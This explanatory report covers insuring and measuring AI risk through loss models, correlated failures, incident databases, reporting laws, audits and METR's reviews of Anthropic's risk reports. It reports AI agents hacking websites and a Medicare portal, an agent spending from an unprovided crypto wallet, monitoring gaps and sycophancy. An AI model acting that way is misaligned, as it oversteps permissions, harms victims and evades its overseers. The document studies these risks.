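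Some losses are too rare or too new to appear in any firm's logs. To estimate losses from criminals' use of AI, researchers instead divide the route to harm into steps and ask experts about each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a paper from the AI risk non-profit SaferAI. The method in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is meant to apply to biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI as well.

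One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on firms with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The criminals break in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steal the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. Without AI, the calculation is

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year.

Each of these numbers rests on several assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start with 200 gangs of about ten people. They assume that 40% attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten, and they give a plausible range of one to 40. The cost of $0.8 million consists of $650,000 to recover from the attack and $165,000 for the ransom, averaged over all victims,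 including the 70% who don't pay.

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack, such as getting in, spreading through the network and encrypting the files. If an attack had nine steps, each with a 74% chance of success, it would succeed 6.7% of the time. With a 79% chance at each step, it would succeed 12% of the time. AI could therefore nearly double the expected damage by helping a little at every step.

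Murray and colleagues checked part of this estimate. Scaled up to all ransomware gangs, their figures come to about $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

To add the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them and then revised them. This process is slow and was used for only one of the nine risk models, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. A computer then drew random values from the estimates and multiplied them together, repeating this 100,000 times.

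With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of annual losses from these ransomware attacks ranged from $8.8 million (5th percentile) to $1.75 billion (95th percentile), a roughly 200-fold difference. The most common result was about $103 million, almost the same as the simple estimate without AI. For AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. This second range may now be more relevant because models have improved a lot since 2025.

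Even these wide ranges may understate the uncertainty. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Some of the links between benchmarks and real attacks are also weak. For example, the model uses a benchmark of hacking puzzles to predict the size of ransoms, although Murray and colleagues say the two are probably only weakly related. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts identify where they disagree.

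Dividing the problem into steps may not give the best estimate. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong forum post, guesses that it would be better to tell experts what an AI model can do and ask them to estimate the annual damage directly. The experts could then use everything they know about the model, not just its benchmark scores. But a single number doesn't show which assumption to check or which defence would help most. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours the step-by-step approach, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. When a new test result changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

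Estimating the risk of biological attacks is harder. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incidents, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines experts' judgement with historical cases and the frequency of comparable events. It models what would happen if AI increased the number of science graduates able to make a pathogen.

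The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. If such an epidemic cost $1 trillion (an invented figure), the expected loss would rise from $3 billion to $15 billion a year. Most of the experts thought these abilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, already matched leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the experts misjudged AI's current abilities, their estimates of the resulting risk may also be wrong.

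A government can use such estimates to decide which risks deserve attention, or whether to require a developer to carry insurance. They are much less useful for setting the developer's premium, because Murray and colleagues estimate the damage from all attackers with access to capable AI, whichever company made it. If criminals could switch to a rival's model, making one developer's model safer might prevent little of that damage, although it could still reduce that developer's liability.

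### When one failure hits every policy

Even an insurer that knew every customer's expected loss would need extra money for bad years. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums with a 30% charge for the worst cases covered claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. Raising the charge to 100% increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers found the insurance worth buying.

Insurers usually reduce the effect of bad luck by selling more policies, since some customers' good years offset others' bad ones. This doesn't work if many customers use the same AI model and it fails for them all at once. Suppose ordinary losses are independent and have a standard deviation of $100,000 per policy. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in a shared model adds $100,000 to the loss on every policy. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy.

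| Policies sold | Ordinary losses only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $14,107 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $9,950 |

The last column never falls below about $9,950. Xu and colleagues give the general formula: if a shared fault has probability *q* and adds an amount *m* to the average loss, the variance of the average approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*m*² as the number of policies grows. Here its square root is

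√(0.01 × 0.99) × $100,000 = $9,950.

The expected loss from the fault is $1,000 per policy per year, but collecting $1,000 from each customer is not enough. An insurer with 10,000 policies would collect $10 million a year for this risk and owe $1 billion if the fault occurred. If it could not raise the rest, it would have a 1% chance of ruin every year, however many policies it sold. To cover the full loss, it would have to hold another $99,000 per policy. If investors wanted an 8% return for tying up that money, this would add $7,920 a year to each premium, almost eight times the expected loss.

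Faults of this kind are plausible because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Besides the three leading model providers, Trout and colleagues point to three cloud companies that provide about 60% of the computing services agents run on. Researchers also found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have exposed customer data at every company using its agents. A court ruling that expanded liability for AI could raise losses for all policyholders even without a technical fault. Agents from different firms could set off a chain of errors by reacting to each other, but Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

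Trout and colleagues note that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from a different provider. A backup helps less when a model starts behaving worse than when it stops working, because everybody notices an outage. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found it sycophantic. If a similar update made refund agents ten times as likely to make false promises for a week, each retailer's customers would lose about $21,000 more than usual, which would not look especially alarming to any single retailer. Across a thousand insured retailers, the extra losses would total $21 million.

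An insurer can reduce the problem by spreading its policies across providers. If its customers were split evenly among three models, and each model had an independent 1% chance of the same fault, the standard deviation would fall from $9,950 to about $5,740. But there are only a few leading providers, and their models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

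For now, most insurers that sell AI cover protect themselves with exclusions and policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. In the example, capping the payout for a shared fault at $20,000 per policy would reduce the standard deviation to about $1,990, but the retailer would have to bear the other $80,000. Trout and colleagues consider exclusions and limits a reasonable start, but they want insurers and modelling firms to develop catastrophe scenarios like those for hurricanes and cyberattacks, with estimates of the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years.

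Correlated losses also complicate discounts for firms that choose a safer model. If an insurer gave a discount for the model with the lowest failure rate, more of its customers would switch to that model, and a fault in it would then affect more policies. The insurer could offset this by charging more for whichever model most of its customers used, but a retailer might then pay less for using a slightly less safe model that few others had chosen. To set this charge, the insurer would need to know which model each agent it covers runs on, including agents its customers bought from other companies. Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically.

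## Incidents, lawsuits and claims: what the record of real harm shows

Insurers normally check a risk model against their customers' later losses. For generative AI, the evidence comes from public incident databases, court filings and insurers' claims files. These sources describe actual or alleged harm outside the laboratory. But most failures never appear in them, and they seldom show both what a failure cost and how many times the same system worked without failing.

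### Who records what

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm and near harm from AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and each incident gets a number. By mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828.

The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups them by theme, with 27 involving scams and impersonation and 25 involving political influence campaigns. Only 11 concern agents and cybersecurity, which come closest to the online retailer's risks. In one of these, a Meta support bot reportedly helped people take over high-profile Instagram accounts. The list also includes robotaxi crashes and invented legal citations. Simon Mylius, who works on a tool for sorting the reports, told *Time* that this mixture makes it very difficult to see trends across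 the whole database.

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, tracks incidents with software instead of volunteers. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But hazards are only potential dangers, and many entries overlap. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

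MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to read the reports and rate the severity of each incident from 1 to 5 on ten types of harm, including financial loss. An insurer would still have to convert these ratings into dollars.

Counts of lawsuits vary just as much. Trout and colleagues started with 415 entries in George Washington University's database of AI litigation, removed four duplicates and searched the rest for terms related to generative AI. They found 217 cases, 173 of them from 2023 to 2025. They also cite a report in The Information, a technology news site, that American consumers filed about 800 suits over AI in 2025, up 140% from 2024. That is over four times the 173 cases found for all three years, so the two counts must use very different definitions. Filed suits also contain only plaintiffs' allegations, so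 they don't show what courts will award.

Insurers' claims files record what insurers paid, but they are private. Many AI losses fall under policies that do not mention AI, known as silent cover, so a claims handler may have no reason to note that AI was involved. Trout and colleagues want insurers to adopt a standard classification and build a shared database, as they have for cyber insurance.

Sharing loss data would help most with common losses. The online retailer faces ten claims a year over false refund promises, so 109 similar retailers would produce enough claims in one year to meet the actuaries' usual standard of 1,082. But the retailer's ten claims total only $6,000. If its policy had a deductible of $25,000 (an invented figure), it would pay them all itself and the insurer would have no record of them. A shared database would therefore need to include losses below the deductible,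 as well as the number of conversations each agent held.

### Incidents per unit of use

A rising count of incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that journalists write about it more. The OECD compares incidents with all news about AI. Its website says that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's incident monitor, describes the share as stable. Neither result is a failure rate, because the amount of news about AI is a poor guide to how much people use it.

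Trout and colleagues try to get closer to the AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, both covering 2023 to 2025. For each index, they divided each data series by its 2023 value, where they had one, and averaged the results.

The incident index combines four series:

- incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's reports of complaints, content it acted against and suspected child abuse material
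- Anthropic's reports of banned accounts and suspected child abuse material
- lawsuits from the university's database.

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending has double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

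Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Incidents therefore doubled each year while usage rose to 4.5 times its previous level, so after two years the ratio of incidents to usage was

(2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.20,

a fall of about 80%. The unrounded figures agree, since incidents rose 3.77-fold and usage 19.26-fold, which gives 19.6%.

To test this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn. It ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. They then left out every pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception left out the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so the incident index included only the companies' own reports. That index rose 145.8-fold, partly because the companies had published so little for 2023.

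These tests show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't detect an error that most of the series share. For example, if failures per use had stayed constant but the share that people reported had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would still have dropped by 80%. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database has grown as AI failures have become less newsworthy. They consider the incident index the weaker of the two because it mixes actual harm, attempted misuse that a company stopped, and allegations in lawsuits. A company that bans more accounts adds to the index even if the bans prevent harm.

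The usage index has its own problems. Newer models may process far more text to answer the same question, which raises the index even if people don't use AI more often. Google's figures also include AI in ordinary web searches.

One comparison avoids some of these difficulties because both halves of the ratio come from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%, whereas the combined indices imply a fall of about 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at finding violations, which would hide part of the improvement. That is plausible, but it also means nobody knows how much of the 80% is real. They conclude only that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents.

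The retailer's insurer can't use the indices as a failure rate because they have no absolute level, but they do support charging by use. If a firm's use grew as fast as the usage index while its failure rate fell by 80%, it would still have nearly four times as many failures. An insurer that based the premium on turnover might not notice the increase.

Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

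| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7-fold |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

This question is much better defined than the incident index, since every harmful response comes from a conversation in the first row. But the improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's published tests on challenging conversations. From these, the researchers inferred that 60% of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that, and they assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. Allowing for errors in the estimates, they calculate a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell as use rose, a 10% chance that it rose, and a 32% chance that the data are inconclusive. When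 they applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either trend, because attackers do not report their failed attempts.

### Whether the worst losses are growing

A lower failure rate does not reduce expected loss if the average cost of a failure rises enough to offset it. If incidents per use really had fallen to 19.6% of their former level, an increase of about fivefold in the average cost per incident would cancel the improvement.

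Trout and colleagues believe that the largest losses are growing. Their first example is a 2022 refund that cost Air Canada a few hundred dollars. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google, alleging that Google's AI search feature had invented claims that cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

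These are examples rather than a measured distribution of losses, and the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the typical incident is no worse. Suppose one incident in 1,000 costs more than $10 million. With 250 incidents a year, a loss that large would happen about once every four years. With 3.77 times as many incidents, it would happen about once a year on average.

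A better reason to expect larger losses is that firms now let AI do more consequential work. An agent that can move money can lose more than a chatbot that only describes a refund policy. Insurers should therefore not cut premiums by 80% based on the incident ratio, and they should monitor what customers allow their agents to do.

### What never reaches the record

Most failures are never publicly reported. Of the retailer's 200 false promises a year, ten lead to claims, and a journalist might write about one or none. The gap between failures and public reports is wider for private conversations. For the question about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated millions of harmful responses but found only two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They therefore treat incident databases as a lower bound on harm.

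News-based databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widespread harms. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others fade or come and go. Settlement amounts are also missing from the record when they are kept secret, as they often are, and insurers outside a case may be least likely to learn about the largest payments.

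Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton became interested in fake videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press, so at least 15 of the 148 incidents from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton had also searched Balkan news sources for missed incidents in the previous three months. This work makes the database more complete, but Atherton warns that a cluster of entries may reflect only where somebody looked.

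Delays in recording incidents can make the latest year look safer than it was. Suppose there are 500 incidents in each of two years, and a database records 60% of them in the year they happen and the rest in the following year. At the end of the second year, it will contain 500 incidents for the first year and 300 for the second, an apparent fall of 40%. Actuaries routinely add an estimate for losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. This works well when the delay is stable, but the delay in the AI Incident Database depends partly on what its editors are researching. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's totals for past years keep changing.

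### What OpenAI found months later

Developers can be slow to learn of their own incidents. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a page to disclose cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the page by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

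In one of these cases, an agent under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment from it to complete a task. In another, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader that OpenAI was using to assess the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour.

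An insurer that renewed a developer's policy on 1 July would probably have set the price without knowing of such cases. If it later plotted them by date of disclosure, it would see a surge in September and October rather than in May and June.

Even the published list is incomplete. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. One case can affect several organisations, so this does not mean that OpenAI had hidden 81 cases. But outsiders found some incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) says the public learned from Reuters that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reports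 that researchers discovered undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, among others.

Victims may learn of an incident even later than the developer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the Australian government as well.

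According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information at that stage. The breach may therefore cost little, and a record of insurance claims might omit it. An insurer would still want to know about it, because the same behaviour on a portal with patients' records could be very expensive.

### What the reporting laws will add

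Several laws now require some AI companies to report incidents. The table's information on who must report and what triggers a report comes from Mengesha and colleagues. The deadlines for the two American laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the news site The Paypers.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control | 15 days | The state |
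| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Leading developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | 15 days in most cases | National authorities |

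None of these laws would require the retailer to report a false refund promise. The American laws cover only developers and only severe events. Mengesha and colleagues say the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. In May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

The laws also do little to make the data available to insurers. Neither American law requires public disclosure of the reports. The EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. An insurer would need to know how many incidents occurred, what each one cost and how much the systems were used, and these laws are unlikely to provide all three.

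Shorter reporting deadlines will help only when a company already knows what happened. A 72-hour limit that starts on discovery would not have produced June reports of the three incidents that OpenAI found in August or September. To detect such incidents sooner, companies have to monitor their agents and keep good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain information about agents for investigators, and discusses how an agent's tool use and written reasoning can reveal the cause of an incident. In the cryptocurrency case, the agent's written reasoning showed that it had questioned whether it had permission to spend the money. Details like this would let an insurer decide whether a clearer instruction or a technical block would have prevented the loss.

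Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* reports that OpenAI also wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. For pricing, the most useful addition to any of these schemes would be a requirement to report how much the system was used.

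### Basing a reward on a firm's record

Incident records do better than laboratory tests on the first of the five questions, whether a tool measures real harm. A record of someone losing money to a chatbot's mistake is direct evidence that such mistakes cost money. Records can also reveal types of failure that testers had not considered, which testers can then add to the next performance evaluation.

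Reviewers often disagree about how severe an incident was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts read the same reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of the harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some language models matched or exceeded this level when the researchers compared their ratings with the reviewers' final, agreed ratings. That makes automated rating practical, but if an insurance discount required a severity rating of 2 rather than 3, who got it would often depend on who did the rating.

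The greatest difficulty is comparing firms fairly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often, because the numbers depend heavily on what each company chose to publish. METR also says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

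Insurers' claims files can be used to estimate the monetary cost of harm, but public databases rarely can. Some public entries mention a sum, such as the $13,000 that scammers demanded or took by imitating a daughter's voice, but these mostly concern fraud by outsiders. They do not help an insurer estimate what a retailer will owe when its own agent makes a mistake.

Firms can also easily make their records look better by looking for fewer incidents or by not reporting those they find. Suppose that an insurer adds $50,000 to a firm's premium for every incident the firm reports, and that outsiders discover one in four of those it hides. The firm will save money by hiding incidents unless each discovery costs it more than $200,000. The insurer could add nothing for near misses that a firm reports promptly, and penalize only those that somebody else discovers. It would lose a simple way of charging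 riskier firms more, but it would learn much more about what firms' agents are doing.

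## Audits and certificates: what an inspection can establish

A firm can hide incidents from its insurer more easily than from an auditor who can read its logs, question its staff and test its software. An auditor can also check things that records of harm don't show, such as whether anyone has the authority to switch off a faulty agent. The value of a good report depends on what the auditor inspected. For the online retailer's agent, a certificate could cover the retailer's management, its technical controls or the agent's results.

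| What the auditor certifies | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | A manager responsible for the agent, a written refund policy, minutes of risk reviews | The agent makes as many false promises as before |
| Technical controls | Tests showing that the agent cannot send a refund promise without staff approval | Staff approve every promise without reading it |
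| Measured outcome | Fewer than one false promise in 5,000 conversations | A rare database leak, or a fault in the next version of the model |

Management is the cheapest of these to inspect, but a firm can improve its paperwork without improving its agent.

An audit of controls usually relies on a sample. If the auditor picks 25 of the year's refund promises at random and finds staff approval for all of them, staff could still be skipping approval for up to 11% of promises, by the same 95% bound that applies to test runs with no failures. The auditor should also ask how many promises staff have rejected, because staff who never reject one are probably not reading them.

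Certifying outcomes takes a lot of testing, because a fair test has to pass good agents as well as fail bad ones. If an agent completes 15,000 simulated conversations without a false promise, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. But the retailer's agent, which fails once in 10,000 conversations, would pass that test only 22% of the time. If the test used 100,000 conversations and allowed up to 12 failures, the retailer's agent would pass 79% of the time, and an agent exactly at the 1-in-5,000 limit would pass only 4% of the time.

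### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a firm to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the firm can omit any of them if it can justify doing so. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is a standard for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and it combines an audit of safeguards with technical tests of the agent.

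| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor inspects | The firm's routines for managing AI | Safeguards on the agent, the policies behind them, and how the agent performs under test |
| Who inspects | A certification body that the firm hires | An accredited auditor that the firm hires |
| How often | A full audit every three years and a smaller one in the years between | Every year, with technical tests at least every quarter |
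| What a pass does not show | How often the agent fails | What its failures would cost, or how it would cope with attacks outside the test |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can outlast several changes of model, because it is based on the firm's routines for managing AI, which do not depend on the model in use. For the same reason, it provides little information about the agent customers deal with today. The firm also chooses which activities the certificate covers. A retailer could have its marketing software certified and leave out its refund agent, so an insurer should read the scope before giving any credit for the certificate.

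AIUC-1 comes closer to measuring the agent, but a pass doesn't show how well the agent did on the tests. Two agents might both pass even if one blocked nearly every attack and the other blocked just enough. To offer their owners different discounts, an insurer would need the test results, the number of attempted attacks and the skill of the attackers.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also competes to provide AI insurance, so it benefits if firms that pass its audit have few claims. But it benefits from selling certificates and policies too. If another insurer bears most of the losses and the company mainly earns fees, it has less reason to keep the standard strict.

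### Whether certified firms are safer

Suppose half of all retailers are careful and the other half are careless. Each careful retailer's agents make 100 false promises a year, and each careless retailer's agents make 300. If 80% of the careful retailers and 20% of the careless ones get a certificate, certified retailers will average 140 false promises a year and the rest 260. Certified retailers would then average 46% fewer false promises even if the audit changed nothing.

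This selection effect complicates one of Arbel's examples in a proposal for rewarding AI safety, the Voluntary Protection Programs run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. Workplaces in these programs have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But a workplace needs a low injury rate to join, so some of the gap must have existed beforehand.

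The correlation is enough for an insurer to offer a discount, but a government that paid every retailer to get certified would waste its money if the audit changed nothing. Researchers could test whether the audit has an effect by offering free audits to a random half of the retailers that want one and comparing the two groups afterwards.

Such a trial would work much better for common failures than for rare ones. A modest number of retailers would be enough to detect a large change in false promises. Database leaks are so rare that the researchers would have to follow about 1,200 retailers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that certification had halved them. All of the retailers would also have to report their leaks.

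### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

No such trial is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a reviewer has to judge the developer's argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, makes such an argument about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Its eight claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment the company knows about will probably do little harm, and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. Other claims concern safeguards that would limit the damage if the company were wrong.

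Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning but ran no tests of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after hearing Anthropic's comments.

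The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

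The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 10% chance that a developer's models are dangerous, and that its methods correctly report a low risk for 95% of safe models. If they also report a low risk for 70% of dangerous models, a low-risk report reduces the chance of danger only from 10% to 7.6%. If they miss just 10% of dangerous models, the same report reduces it to 1.2%.

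Anthropic lists several ways its methods could miss a problem. Models may detect tests more often than the company believes, they may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The possibility of sudden change is also a problem for METR's conclusion. Finding that a model is safe because it is weak gives no assurance about its successor, so a certificate based on this review should expire as soon as Anthropic starts using a more capable model.

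METR had reached similar conclusions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is good evidence about common faults but very weak evidence about rare ones.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the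 model had automated a key field.

The verdicts are a series of passes. The criticisms are more useful to an insurer because they show what Anthropic should fix before the next report, such as the survey. The insurer could make cover conditional on those fixes without quantifying the risk.

### How much the reviewer can see and publish

METR's access varied considerably between reviews. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests on the model. It did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

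On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk-assessment team has. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the company also provided hardware and office space, and it kept no veto over whether METR could publish its risk analyses.

Greater access did not make the findings easier for outsiders to check. On 5 November, METR published two documents that drew on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judges it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This warning came nearly four months after that date, which limits its use to an insurer. METR's *Independent Assessment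 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that verification is the wrong goal for now, because companies' claims about the loss of control over AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence instead. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. An insurer can sign a confidentiality agreement to read unpublished evidence, but rival developers, customers and the public need it to be published.

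Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at those companies. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot end its supervision by the government.

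METR called a report "far from adequate" while Anthropic held a veto, which counts against the suggestion that friendship has silenced METR. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can criticise Anthropic's monitoring, but it cannot order the company to improve it or delay a release until it does. A regulator that attached a legal benefit to such reviews would also need to stop developers from dismissing a reviewer after an unfavourable review. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at each release. A fixed schedule would at least make it obvious when a company had ended its reviews.

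### Laws that attach something to a check

Several governments have proposed or passed laws that rely on private inspectors. In the leading American model, the state licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether developers meet set safety outcomes. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes the Connecticut, California and federal schemes in the table. The Illinois entry comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

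| Scheme | Who checks | What follows from the check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five IVOs that the state's consumer-protection department approves | A certificate helps a company in court but is not a complete shield | Law passed in spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | A private body that the attorney general accredits | Protection from tort liability, meaning civil claims for harm | Failed in the 2026 session |
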